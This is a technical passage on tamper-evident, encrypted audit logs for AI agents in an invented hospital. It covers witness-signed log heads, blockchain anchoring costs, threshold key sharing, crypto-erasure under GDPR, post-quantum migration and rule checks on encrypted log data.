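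Witnesses compare heads on everyone's behalf. Each witness stores the last head it signed. When the hospital sends a new head with a consistency proof, the witness checks that the new log extends the old one, then signs the new head. It receives only hashes, not the entries. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) uses such a log to store encrypted receipts from the services that an AI agent calls, and credits the witness idea to CoSi, a 2016 protocol by Syta and colleagues.

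The more signatures readers demand, the more dishonest witnesses a split view requires. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers accept any head with three signatures. One dishonest witness is then enough for a split view. It signs both heads, while two honest witnesses see and sign only the first, and the other two only the second. If readers demand four signatures, at least three dishonest witnesses would have to sign both heads. In general, with *n* witnesses and *q* required signatures, a split view takes at least 2*q* − *n* dishonest witnesses.

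A higher threshold makes the log easier to disrupt. If readers demand four signatures and two of the five witnesses are offline, the hospital cannot publish an acceptable head. The calculation is worthless if the hospital picks and pays all five witnesses. A regulator, a patients' organisation and a hospital in another region would be more convincing witnesses.

In a consortium ledger, several named organisations each keep a copy and vote on additions. Standard voting protocols work as long as fewer than a third of the members are dishonest, so a ledger run by seven hospitals could tolerate two dishonest members. Trusted hardware can raise that limit. But hospitals that rent the same model may all want to hide the same failure, so they may be less independent than their number suggests. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists permissioned ledgers, timestamping services and transparency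 logs as alternatives to a public blockchain, with similar properties under different trust assumptions. It also warns that readers must still trust the operator if an append-only log is under the operator's own control.

A public blockchain lets strangers check a head without first agreeing on an intermediary. They still need to know which address the hospital publishes from. If the hospital gave the regulator one address and the lawyer another, each would find a different valid series of heads on the same blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore want operators to announce their address separately, for example in a signed document. If one address publishes two heads for the same period, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

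No outside party can vouch for events that the hospital never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves this for independent checkpoints in general.

### The cost of anchoring on a blockchain

Agent Flight Recorder puts each group of 100 entries into a Merkle tree. It then hashes the top of the tree together with the previous group's published hash and publishes the result, so a missing group leaves a visible gap.

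Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 100 of these publications on a test network. Ethereum, a large public blockchain, charges for computation in units called gas, and each publication used an average of 91,800 units. Using assumed fees and an assumed exchange rate of $2,500 per ether, they estimated that anchoring 100,000 entries would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a layer 2 network, which processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum.

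At those prices, the hospital would pay about $300,000 a year to anchor every 100 entries on Ethereum, or $100 on the layer 2 network. Anchoring once an hour would cut this to roughly $60,000 or $20. Ethereum costs 3,000 times as much in both cases, though fees and exchange rates fluctuate, so these figures are only a guide to scale. Using the layer 2 network would mean relying on another party, because many such networks have a single operator that orders transactions and could delay the hospital's. The hospital may be able to avoid such a delay by submitting transactions directly to Ethereum.

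The protections add little work for the logging machine. Recording an entry took a median of 47.6 microseconds with all of them on, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, and storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes. The slowest 1% of entries took about 30 milliseconds, because the software prepares and signs a blockchain transaction after every hundredth entry. Most of these tests used synthetic events, but the added time was also small on 38 events from real coding agents.

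If the hospital publishes an anchor every 100 entries, it could still alter about the last 12 minutes of entries on a typical day. It could also lengthen that window by publishing an anchor late and blaming a network fault, and only someone watching the schedule would notice the delay.

Bindschaedler and colleagues write that a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain where the parties have already agreed on an auditor. A hospital and its regulator know each other in advance, so witnesses look like the better choice for most hospital logs. The case for a blockchain is stronger in a dispute between organisations with no authority in common, such as a hospital and a foreign supplier. An isolated military network would first need a way to send its log heads outside.

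### What a published head reveals

An outsider cannot guess salted entries from a head, but publishing the head still reveals information. Each Agent Flight Recorder anchor exposes the sender's address, a running number and the time. Because each anchor covers 100 entries, an outsider could use the time between anchors to track how busy the hospital is. The hospital could not delete these anchors from a public blockchain.

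If the hospital published hourly and left out the number of entries, the public could not see how quickly it was adding entries. But witnesses need that number to check a consistency proof, so they would still learn the hospital's workload unless the hospital added dummy entries.

Data published alongside a hash can reveal more than the hash. The receipts in Figuera's design are encrypted, but their headers contain a readable hash of the agent's authorisation token and an identifier for the service's signing key. Anyone can group the receipts that share a token and see which services issued them. If a patient's own agent used a cancer clinic's booking system, the header alone could suggest a diagnosis.

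Proofs also leak a little information. The inclusion proof for entry 6 contains *e*, the hash of entry 5, which may concern a different patient. If that hash has no salt, someone with the proof could test guesses about entry 5 against it. Even with salts, the proof shows the entry's position in the log, so two patients who compared proofs could work out how many entries the hospital had made between theirs.

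## Encryption, keys and deletion

Inclusion and consistency proofs show that an entry is unaltered without revealing its contents. Eventually an investigator has to read some of the records and the hospital has to delete others, and both tasks depend on who holds the encryption keys.

### Locking a record

Log designers commonly encrypt each record with its own key and then encrypt that key, a method called envelope encryption. For the hospital's call at 14:07 on Tuesday, the steps are:

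1. The logging software generates a random 256-bit key for this entry alone.
2. It encrypts the full record, salts included, with that key. The usual cipher is AES, a symmetric standard.
3. It encrypts the entry key under the public key of a custodian, such as a regulator. This is called wrapping the key.
4. It hashes the ciphertext (the encrypted record) and puts the hash in the evidence item, next to the salted commitments to each field.
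5. It erases the unwrapped entry key from memory.

To open the entry, the custodian unwraps the key with its private key, decrypts the record and checks every field against the commitments.

That check is necessary even if the hash of the ciphertext matches. AES-GCM, a very common way of using AES, lets someone who chooses both keys build one ciphertext that decrypts to two different texts. A dishonest hospital could log such a ciphertext, then give one key to the regulator and the other to a patient's lawyer. The commitments prevent this, because only one of the two texts can match them.

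The hospital could also wrap a useless key, and nobody would notice until an investigation. The custodian can guard against this by opening random entries on a machine that checks the commitments without displaying their contents. If 1% of the wrapped keys were useless, a sample of 300 entries would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Encrypting every entry with its own key limits what an auditor can read when one entry is opened, but to delete a patient's data the hospital has to find all of that patient's entries. With one key per patient, the hospital could delete everything at once, but an auditor who received the key for one visit could read all the others. Two layers of keys solve both problems. The hospital encrypts each entry key under a patient key and wraps only the patient key for the custodian, who can then give an auditor the key to a single entry.

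The wrapped keys should stay out of the append-only log. If the log contained keys wrapped for the regulator, the hospital could never remove them, and the regulator could open every entry for as long as it kept its private key. Destroying that private key to delete one entry would make all the others unreadable too.

### Three of five key holders

A custodian who held the only decryption key could read every log, or could lose the key and make the logs unreadable. Threshold decryption avoids both risks by dividing the key into shares and requiring a set number of them to decrypt. A hospital might give one share each to its privacy officer, the regulator, a patients' organisation, another hospital and a notary, and require any three of the five to decrypt a log.

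The standard method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the private key in a curve. Real keys have more than 70 digits, but suppose the key is 7 and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 17. The software picks two random numbers, here 3 and 5, and defines

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 5*x*² (mod 17)

Holder 1 receives *f*(1), holder 2 receives *f*(2), and so on, which gives shares of 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11. Any three points determine the curve, and its value at zero is the key. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the calculation is

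3 × 15 − 3 × 16 + 10 = 7

Even together, holders 1 and 2 learn nothing about the key, because for each of the 17 possible keys exactly one such curve passes through their two points.

Combining shares this way puts the whole private key on one machine, where someone could copy it and open every entry. Threshold decryption avoids this by having the holders apply their shares to the wrapped key instead. In ElGamal, an older public-key scheme, the private key is *s* and the public key is *g*ˢ, where *g* is a public number. To wrap an entry key *K*, the software picks a random *r* and stores *R* = *g*ʳ and *W* = *K* × *g*ʳˢ. Each holder raises *R* to the power of their share and sends the auditor the result, *Dᵢ*. The auditor combines the results with the same multipliers as before, now used as powers:

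*D*₁³ × *D*₂⁻³ × *D*₃ = *g*ʳˢ

Dividing *W* by this number gives *K*. Nobody has assembled the private key, and the three results do not help to open any other entry.

A large quantum computer would break ElGamal, and the US standard for its replacement, ML-KEM, does not define a threshold version. The hospital could instead split each entry key into five shares and wrap each share under a different holder's ML-KEM key. Reassembling an entry key would expose only that entry. At ML-KEM's highest security level, each wrapped share takes about 1.6 kilobytes, so five shares per entry would add 96 megabytes a day to the hospital's 240 megabytes of records.

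The table compares arrangements, assuming each holder has a 5% chance of losing their share over ten years, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Holders who could collude to read an entry | Losses or refusals that block access | Chance of losing access in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Three of three | 3 | 1 | 14% |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 | 0.1% |
| Four of five | 4 | 2 | 2.3% |

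The cryptologists who had to void their election in 2025 had used a scheme that needed all three key holders. Requiring any three of five holders protects equally well against collusion between two of them, and it still works if two keys are lost. However, it offers no protection if the hospital appoints three of the five holders, because three colluding holders could open entries on a private machine and leave no trace in the log.

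Refusals are harder to plan for than losses, because a holder who doesn't want to cooperate can claim to have lost the share. The holders' contracts should therefore specify a deadline for responding and who can overrule a refusal. After a real loss, the remaining holders can issue new shares from a new curve with the same value at zero. They have to delete the old shares, since any three of those would still reveal that value.

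### Logging each opening

Custodians could misuse records, as hospital staff have misused patient files, so each opening of an entry needs its own log entry. The auditor first logs a request that names the entry, the reason and the legal authority for opening it. The log keeper returns an inclusion proof against a log head that witnesses have signed, and each key holder checks this proof before contributing a key share. The auditor cannot open an entry without leaving a record unless three holders agree to skip the check.

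The request may itself be sensitive. If a regulator asks to open 40 records from one ward, the hospital can guess what the investigation is about. The auditor can encrypt the request so that only the key holders can read it, but a hospital that keeps the log will still see that someone has made a request. The log also cannot show what the auditor does with the text after decrypting it.

### Deleting the contents and keeping the chain

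Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the next link, but privacy law may require the hospital to delete the entry's contents. In crypto-erasure, the hospital destroys the key to the encrypted record but keeps the entry's hashes, which is meant to make the contents unreadable without breaking the chain.

aiAuthZ, the gateway that checks AI agents' tool calls, uses a variant of this. As Kodathala describes it, each row's hash covers the gateway's decision and a digest (a plain hash) of the content, but not the encrypted content itself. When a row passes its retention period, the software clears the encrypted content, marks the row as redacted and logs the redaction. The chain still verifies because nothing that the hashes cover has changed. The project's 58 software tests, which include this case, all pass.

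aiAuthZ encrypts everything under one master key, so it can't destroy the key to a single row and deletes the row's ciphertext instead. Kodathala writes that the contents then "become unrecoverable", but an earlier backup would still contain the ciphertext, and the master key would still decrypt it. If each row had its own key, destroying that key would make every copy of the row unreadable, as long as no backup contained the key.

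The digest left in the chain can also reveal what was deleted, because Kodathala's description includes no salt. Suppose a deleted tool call asked for a patient's next free appointment at a certain clinic. An attacker who knows the format of such calls has to guess only the NHS number and the clinic. With about 900 million valid NHS numbers and 40 clinics, there would be about 36 billion combinations. A graphics card computing a billion hashes a second would try them all in 36 seconds and recover the deleted request.

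Salted commitments prevent this only if the hospital also destroys the salts. If it stores them inside the encrypted record, destroying the entry key makes both unreadable. An auditor who opened the entry earlier may still have a salt and must delete it too. Even then, the log still contains the entry's time, which may be enough to identify the patient.

Crypto-erasure also lets the hospital destroy evidence in a way that looks legitimate. To prevent this, an independent body could store a copy of the encrypted records, and the five holders could store their own key shares. The entry would then stay readable until at least three holders had destroyed their shares. They could refuse to do so while a complaint was open. But no holder can prove that its share is gone, because a copy may exist elsewhere.

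### Whether destroying a key counts as erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased but does not define erasure. The right has exceptions, including for data that an organisation must keep by law or needs for legal claims, so a patient often can't insist on deletion before the hospital's retention period ends. After that the hospital normally has to delete the data even if nobody asks, because the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires.

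In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, CNIL, the French data-protection authority, concluded that destroying the key to encrypted data, or the secret values behind a commitment, can make the data practically inaccessible and come close to the effect of erasure. CNIL did not call this erasure, because the data would still exist on the blockchain, and it left open whether destroying the key or secret values is legally equivalent to erasure.

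The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, was more cautious in its April 2025 draft guidelines. It said that encrypted personal data is still personal data and warned that encryption may weaken over the long life of a blockchain. It advised against putting personal data on a blockchain where this conflicts with data-protection principles.

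Under the GDPR, data is anonymous if nobody has means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person. This is the best argument for key destruction, because once every copy of the key is gone, nobody can read the record with today's methods. The objection is that methods improve, and that the hospital cannot prove it destroyed every copy. A cautious hospital would therefore delete the ciphertext as well as the key and leave only salted commitments in the log, which is much easier to defend than keeping a patient's encrypted file indefinitely.

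The question of deletion arises less often where the GDPR does not apply. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, lets patients ask for corrections but gives them no general right to deletion, and the GDPR does not cover national security.

### Secrets that must last for decades

An attacker can copy encrypted records now and wait for a way to decrypt them. The NSA (2026), the US agency that sets security rules for classified networks, says adversaries are already doing this. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that the agency wants to protect some secrets for 75 years or more. A newborn's medical record could stay sensitive for that long.

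The wrapped key is the weak point in envelope encryption. Quantum computers are not expected to threaten AES with 256-bit keys, but a large one would break the elliptic-curve cryptography that many systems use to wrap keys. An attacker who had copied both a record and its wrapped key could then read the record. Crypto-erasure wouldn't help, because the attacker would still have the wrapped key. An attacker who had copied only the record would have no key to unwrap, so the hospital should keep its wrapped keys away from the company that stores its records.

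### What the December 2026 announcements changed

On 30 November, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA. Both are post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The research suggests that the structured lattices they use are weaker than unstructured ones. But according to SMBlog, exploiting this weakness would take a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe". NIST (2026), the US standards agency, assessed the results and remains confident in its post-quantum standards.

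The other finding affects cryptography already in use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that each had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They kept the details secret, including which algorithms are affected. They said the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice research, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public.

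Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's stated confidence seems to cover only the published lattice research. The explicit assurance that the secret findings leave the new standards intact therefore comes from the two companies. The US government's advice to move to those standards faster is consistent with that assurance.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has also confirmed the discovery, which it learned of from its US partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms in current use. Whitehouse would not say which algorithms, or whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He saw no immediate threat and did not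 expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The NCSC kept its timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030.

Outsiders have tried to identify the algorithms from the NSA's technical advice. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves such as P-256 and Curve25519 are broken or much weaker than experts believed. Under the advice, operators should look for these curves but can use the larger curve P-384 and the older RSA method as stopgaps. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits. Soghoian adds that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense. This makes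 Valsorda's inference more plausible, but it is still unconfirmed.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher. The attack does not affect any system in use. The table shows what all this means for a log.

| Part of the log | Usual algorithm | Position in early December 2026 |
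|---|---|---|
| Encrypting records | AES-256 | Known attack works only on a reduced version |
| Wrapping keys, older systems | 256-bit elliptic curves | Weakness suspected, not confirmed |
| Wrapping keys, newer systems | ML-KEM | Unaffected, according to the two companies |
| Signing log heads, older systems | 256-bit elliptic curves | Weakness suspected, not confirmed |
| Signing log heads, newer systems | ML-DSA | Unaffected, according to the two companies |
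| Hashing entries | SHA-256 | No weakness announced |

### Moving a log to new algorithms

The hospital can act without knowing which algorithm failed. If it waited until the end of 2030 to change how it wraps keys, it would add about 17.5 million entries under the old method. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

Military systems have less time. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports a deadline of 1 January under CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms for national security systems. The NSA also warns that signature checks built into hardware may be impossible to change after purchase, so an armed force may have to replace a logging device to change its algorithms.

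Post-quantum signatures are also much larger. With the version of ML-DSA that CNSA 2.0 requires, a signature takes 4,627 bytes instead of 64. Signing every evidence item would increase the hospital's yearly evidence from two gigabytes to 22. The hospital could avoid most of this increase by signing only the hourly log head.

Using a standard algorithm is safer than inventing one. *Post-Quantum Authentication Protocol for Internet of Medical Things* (Sutradhar and Venkatesh, 2026) describes a prototype that signs medical reports with its own lattice scheme and keeps patients' details off its hash-chained ledger. The published verification step checks an equation but doesn't check that the numbers in the signature are small, which lattice signatures need to be secure. Without that check, anyone can use ordinary linear algebra to compute a substitute private key from the public one and sign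 false reports.

### Why integrity can be renewed and secrecy cannot

New algorithms can't protect records that an attacker has already copied. The hospital can re-encrypt its own copy of an old record under ML-KEM, but a copy the attacker made last year keeps its old wrapping. If that wrapping fails, the attacker can read the copy regardless of what the hospital does later.

A hospital can renew the evidence that a log is unaltered if it acts before anyone can forge signatures made with the old algorithm. Suppose it signed a log head with P-256 in March 2026. In January 2027 it uses ML-DSA to sign both that head and the old signature, and independent witnesses add the date and new signatures of their own. Someone who learns to forge P-256 signatures in 2029 could produce a false head dated March 2026, but it would lack the signatures from January 2027.

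The hospital has to renew only the latest head, because that head covers every earlier entry. If the hash function were weakening, an attacker might be able to substitute records under an old head even if the head had new signatures. The hospital would then have to hash all its surviving records again with a new function. Hashing a year's 88 gigabytes at 500 megabytes a second would take about three minutes. RFC 4998, a 2007 internet standard for long-term archives, describes both kinds of renewal.

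Secret discoveries of weaknesses make it harder to know whether signatures were renewed in time. Anthropic and OpenAI write that the weaknesses "have always existed", and Soghoian asks who found them first. If a foreign intelligence service could already forge signatures in 2025, a renewal in 2027 could add new signatures to a forged head just as it would to a genuine one. Witnesses and auditors have safer evidence in the heads they stored at the time, because they can compare those hashes directly without relying on the old signatures.

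## Checking rules on entries that stay encrypted

Opening entries one at a time suits an investigation into a few known events. A routine check, such as whether only doctors opened prescriptions last year, has to cover every entry. The hospital could give the auditor the keys to all 4.4 million entries, but that would let the auditor read the whole log just to answer a yes-or-no question. Some kinds of encryption let a computer check such a rule without decrypting the entries.

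### Ciphertexts that allow comparison

Ordinary encryption adds fresh randomness to every message, so a doctor's name gives a different ciphertext each time. Deterministic encryption leaves out the randomness, so equal plaintexts give equal ciphertexts under the same key, and a database can match encrypted names as easily as readable ones. Order-preserving encryption also keeps the order of the plaintexts. If *m*₁ > *m*₂, then Enc(*m*₁) > Enc(*m*₂), which lets a computer sort encrypted dates without decrypting them.

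Chowdhury, Garg and colleagues (2015), in *Equivalence-based Security for Querying Encrypted Databases*, used these ideas to build Eunomia, a system that checks privacy rules on encrypted logs. An organisation such as a hospital encrypts its log and uploads it to a cloud company, whose server runs the audit without a decryption key. The server returns an encrypted list of violations, which the organisation decrypts.

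### A staff rule as a match between two tables

Suppose only doctors may open prescriptions. One table in the log lists who opened prescriptions, and another lists each employee's role. Databases combine such tables with a join, which pairs rows that share a value. Eunomia encrypts the names in both tables with the same key, so the server can join the tables on the ciphertexts. In this invented example, each ciphertext is shortened to four characters.

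| Name in the prescription table | Role beside that name in the staff table | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7c1e | d04a | Complies |
| 52b9 | 88f3 | Breaks the rule |

The server must know that d04a stands for "Doctor" to apply the rule. It reports 52b9 as a violation without learning whose name it stands for. An intelligence agency could use the same join to check that every analyst who asked the model about a source was cleared for it. The server would still see how many analysts had asked about the same source.

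When a rule depends on human judgement or on information missing from the log, Eunomia checks what it can and returns the rest of the rule for someone to settle later.

### A time limit as a comparison of shifted dates

Another of Chowdhury and colleagues' examples lets billing staff open an outpatient's record only if the patient visited within the last month. With a limit of 30 days, the rule becomes two comparisons:

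visit ≤ access and access ≤ visit + 30

The server cannot add 30 to an encrypted date, so the hospital does the addition beforehand. It shifts every date by each number of days in the rules, sorts all the results and gives the server only their ranks. Suppose a patient visited on day 100, and billing staff opened the record on days 125 and 140.

| Encrypted date | Rank without a shift | Rank after adding 30 days |
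|---|---|---|
| Visit (day 100) | 1 | 3 |
| First access (day 125) | 2 | 5 |
| Second access (day 140) | 4 | 6 |

The first access has rank 2, which lies between 1 and 3, so it complies. The second has rank 4, so it came too late. The server can read the ranks but not the days in brackets.

Each additional time limit adds another set of shifted dates and reveals more about the gaps between events. In a busy log, the order of entries alone nearly reveals their times. For example, at 12,000 entries a day, the 1.2-millionth entry dates from about day 100.

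### The price of deciding later

In the first of Eunomia's two versions, the hospital decides before encryption which columns the server will need to compare, and encrypts them with the same key. A new rule that compares other columns would require the hospital to re-encrypt parts of the log.

The second version gives every column its own key and stores a keyed hash beside each encrypted value. To allow a comparison between two columns with keys *k*₁ and *k*₂, the hospital gives the server a token, *k*₂/*k*₁. The server uses it to convert one column's hashes:

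Hash(*k*₁, *v*) × (*k*₂/*k*₁) = Hash(*k*₂, *v*)

If the converted hash matches a hash in the second column, the two values are the same. The hospital can issue different tokens for each audit, but it cannot take a token back from a server that has kept a copy.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested both versions on synthetic logs with 2,000 to 14,000 privacy-sensitive actions. The rules came from 13 clauses of HIPAA and four of a US financial privacy law. Times are relative to the same audit on an unencrypted log.

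| Version | Extra time | Size of the largest log, originally 17 MB |
|---|---|---|
| Columns fixed in advance | 3% to 9% | 67.3 MB |
| Columns chosen later | 63% to 406% | 267 MB |

The first version is fast because the server does no cryptography during the audit and only compares longer values. The second version spends most of its extra time reading a much larger database, and the reading time per action grew in proportion to the database's size. The largest test was about the size of one day's log at the hospital, so the 406% figure is not a safe estimate for a year's log.

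The second version's hashes also rely on a 192-bit elliptic curve, which is smaller than the 256-bit curves whose security is now in doubt. An attacker who broke it could compare columns without tokens. A new deployment would need a different hash scheme.

### What the server can learn

Chowdhury and colleagues' security theorem divides all possible logs into classes. Two logs belong to the same class if they agree on everything that the encryption reveals:

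- the layout of the tables and the number of rows in each
- which values are equal, within a column or between columns that the rules compare
- where the rules' own terms, such as "Doctor", appear
- the length of each value
- the order of all the times, including the shifted ones

According to the theorem, the server can learn only which class the log belongs to. In the proof, an attacker picks two logs from one class and receives the encryption of one of them, chosen at random. No efficient attacker can guess which log it is with a probability noticeably better than one half.

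The proof assumes that the server may study everything it stores but follows the protocol and runs the audit correctly. A dishonest server could leave a violation out of its answer, and Eunomia has no check for this.

The hospital is fully trusted. It writes the log, encrypts it and decrypts the violations, so Eunomia protects an honest hospital from its cloud company. To audit the hospital itself, an auditor could take the company's place, run the rules on the encrypted log and ask the key holders to decrypt only the violations. The auditor would also have to confirm that the encrypted columns match the commitments in the evidence items, because Chowdhury and colleagues leave the log's integrity to other tools.

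### Recovering medical data from frequencies

A class can contain a vast number of logs, only one of which is plausible. Suppose an attacker knows that a column records patients' sex and sees one ciphertext in 58% of rows and another in the remaining 42%. Most hospitals have more female than male patients, so the attacker can guess which ciphertext means "female" without breaking any encryption.

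Naveed, Kamara and Wright (2015), in *Inference Attacks on Property-Preserving Encrypted Databases*, tested inference attacks on real patient data from the 200 largest hospitals in a 2009 US sample. The attacker had only the encrypted columns and statistics that were public or could be bought. For the main results, the statistics came from a 2004 sample, which shared fewer than 4% of its hospitals with the 2009 sample.

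The simplest attack on deterministic encryption ranks the ciphertexts by frequency and matches each with the value of the same rank in the older data. Another version, which looks for the closest overall match between the two sets of frequencies, performed equally well. With order-preserving encryption, the attacker also knows what share of the column lies below each ciphertext. A ciphertext higher than 90% of the column probably encrypts a value higher than 90% of the older data.

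| Attribute | Recovered under deterministic encryption | Recovered under order-preserving encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying | All patients at 99% of hospitals | All patients at every hospital |
| Severity of disease | All patients at 51% of hospitals | All patients at every hospital |
| Length of stay | At least 83% of patients at half of hospitals | At least 99.77% of patients at every hospital |
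| Age | At least 10% of patients at 84.5% of hospitals | At least 99% of patients at 82.5% of hospitals |

Most of the attacks took less than a second per hospital on a laptop, and the slowest took 36 seconds. Naveed and colleagues call their results a lower bound because they ignored everything an attacker could learn from watching queries. They advise against using such databases for medical records. *Order-Revealing Encryption* (2016), which studies a related method, describes databases with order-preserving encryption as "extremely vulnerable" to these attacks.

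The attacks are consistent with Eunomia's theorem, because they use only information that the theorem allows the server to have. A technical report by Chowdhury and colleagues states that Eunomia "leaks the frequency distribution in any column". The published version adds that the proof assumes all logs in a class are equally likely beforehand, and that the theorem may not apply if an attacker knows some are more likely than others.

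Chowdhury and colleagues reply that attackers can rarely guess the frequencies of names or social security numbers, and that Naveed and colleagues attacked only columns that do not identify anyone. This argument is reasonable for columns where almost every value is unique. It is weaker for staff names in an access log, because a colleague may know who works the most shifts. It also doesn't cover diagnoses, which a hospital must protect as well as names.

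Eunomia preserves order only for times, so the deterministic column of the table applies better to its other fields. A hospital could expose less information by using ordinary encryption for every field that no rule compares. For the prescription rule, it would have to expose patterns only in staff names and roles.

### Searching for a keyword

Waters, Balfanz and colleagues (2004), in *Building an Encrypted and Searchable Audit Log*, offer a way to find entries without revealing frequencies in advance. Their system uses identity-based encryption, in which any piece of text can serve as a public key. A trusted escrow agent holds a master secret and can derive the private key for any text. A search works as follows:

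1. The logging software encrypts each entry with a new random key.
2. It encrypts that key, together with a fixed marker, once for each keyword in the entry. The keyword itself, such as "user: Alice Smith", is the public key.
3. An investigator asks the escrow agent for the private key to "user: Alice Smith".
4. The investigator tries this key on every entry. Where the marker appears, the rest of the result is the entry's key, and the investigator can read the entry.

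The encryption is randomised, so two entries with the same keyword look unrelated until someone obtains the private key for that keyword. That key doesn't work for any other keyword. The logging machine has no secret that would let an intruder read old entries.

On a 2.8 GHz Pentium 4, encrypting for a new keyword took 180 milliseconds, or 5 milliseconds if the software had used the keyword before. A search took 81 milliseconds per entry. At that speed, searching a year of the hospital's log would take about four days. A current processor needs roughly a millisecond per entry, so the same search would take a little more than an hour.

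Waters and colleagues also describe an index that needs only one such operation per block of entries, though they had not yet built it. With hourly blocks, even the old processor could search a year of entries in 12 minutes. But the lengths of the encrypted index items would reveal something about how often keywords occur in each block.

Keyword search can't test whether one time is within 30 days of another. It also finds only the words that the software extracted when it wrote the entry. If nobody chose drug names as keywords, an auditor can't later search for a recalled drug.

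An investigator who keeps a keyword's private key can continue to search new entries with it. In *Time-scoped searching of encrypted audit logs*, Davis, Monrose and Reiter (2004) limit each search permission to certain keywords and time periods, and guarantee that the investigator receives every matching record. The guarantee covers only what reached the log, and they assume that the server records events faithfully until someone compromises it.

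As with older ways of wrapping keys, a large quantum computer would break this kind of identity-based encryption and expose the entry keys.

### Computing on encrypted values

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server do any calculation on ciphertexts and get an encrypted result. The server doesn't learn which values are equal or which rows match. *FHE-SQL* (Tseng, Hsu and Liao, 2025) describes a database that works this way. To find doctors, the server compares an encrypted "Doctor" with the role in every row. Each comparison gives an encrypted 1 or 0, which the server uses to turn non-matching rows into encrypted zeros. It then returns all the rows, and whoever has the key can see which ones matched.

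ECRYPT-EU (2016), the blog of a European cryptography network, describes attacks that work against any kind of encryption because they use only how much data a query returns or which records it touches. FHE-SQL defeats these attacks by treating every row the same way, so it cannot use an index to skip rows.

It also needs a lot of storage. Each encrypted value takes between 100 kilobytes and 10 megabytes, so one column of the hospital's entries for the year would take between 440 gigabytes and 44 terabytes. A search that returned the whole column would send back just as much data. A count would send back far less, because the server could add up the encrypted ones and zeros and return only the total.

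Newer systems pack many values into one ciphertext, but encryption still makes the data much larger. *BEDCrypt* (2026), which analyses intervals such as stretches of DNA, turned a dataset of 10.86 megabytes into an upload of 24,420 megabytes. A hospital would make that upload only once, and later queries took between 26.5 and 44.9 seconds. At the same ratio, a year's log with 100 bytes of structured data per entry would grow from 440 megabytes to about one terabyte, which a hospital could store. The ratio depends heavily on how a system encodes its data.

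Comparisons take most of the time in many queries, and the data's owner can do them in advance. In *HULK* (2026), the owner checks each row against likely conditions, such as "role is doctor", and stores the answers as encrypted bits. In tests on standard business queries whose conditions were all known in advance, this removed comparisons that had taken 84.4% to 98.1% of the running time. On average, owners could prepare about 70% of the conditions in the two sets of benchmark queries. In an audit, however, the owner is the hospital, which could store a false "yes" for a nurse. The auditor would need to open a random sample of rows or demand a zero-knowledge proof that the bits are correct.

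The same encryption can hide the auditor's query from the hospital. Isozaki and Bratina (2026), in *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU*, searched a billion items for those most similar to an encrypted query in about six seconds. An auditor could search this way for prompts that resemble a known failure. The search is fast because it examines only a small group of candidates, and the correct item was among the top ten results 90% of the time. It can therefore find leads, but it cannot show that no such prompt exists.

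Someone also has to decrypt the result. If the hospital has the only key, it can report zero violations whatever the ciphertext contains. If the auditor has it, the auditor can decrypt the whole log. Threshold decryption is better. Several parties each hold a share of the key and agree to decrypt only the final answer.

### Matching the method to the question

The choice of method depends on the audit question. These examples come from the invented hospital.

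| Audit question | Suitable method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone except a doctor open a prescription? | Deterministic encryption, as in Eunomia | The server sees how often each name and role occurs |
| Did a clinician review every override within 30 days? | Eunomia's shifted dates | The server sees the order of events |
| Which entries concern a recalled drug? | Keyword search | The software must have extracted the drug's name |
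| How long did clinicians take, on average, to sign a draft? | Homomorphic encryption | Large ciphertexts, and someone must decrypt the answer |
| Was the advice medically sound? | Opening a sample of entries | A qualified person has to read the text |

Eunomia cannot answer the fourth question because it supports counts but not sums or averages. To answer the last question, a homomorphic system could in principle run another model over the encrypted text, but the auditor would then depend on that model's medical judgement.

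Two recent designs decrypt the entries an auditor selects instead of running encrypted queries. In *Policy-Compliant Cloud Storage Systems* (2026), a regulator can filter a log by record and period, and the system decrypts and checks each entry before showing it. The system pauses logging while it retrieves the entries, so an AI system that kept running would need somewhere to queue new events. The Agent Flight Recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues derives a separate key for each event from a master secret. An operator can release the keys to three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest, but the auditor depends on the operator to release them.

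Neither design helps an auditor decide which three events to open. A rule check on encrypted columns could do that. If it flagged 12 prescriptions among a year's 4.4 million entries, the key holders could open only those 12.

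## Proving facts about secret records

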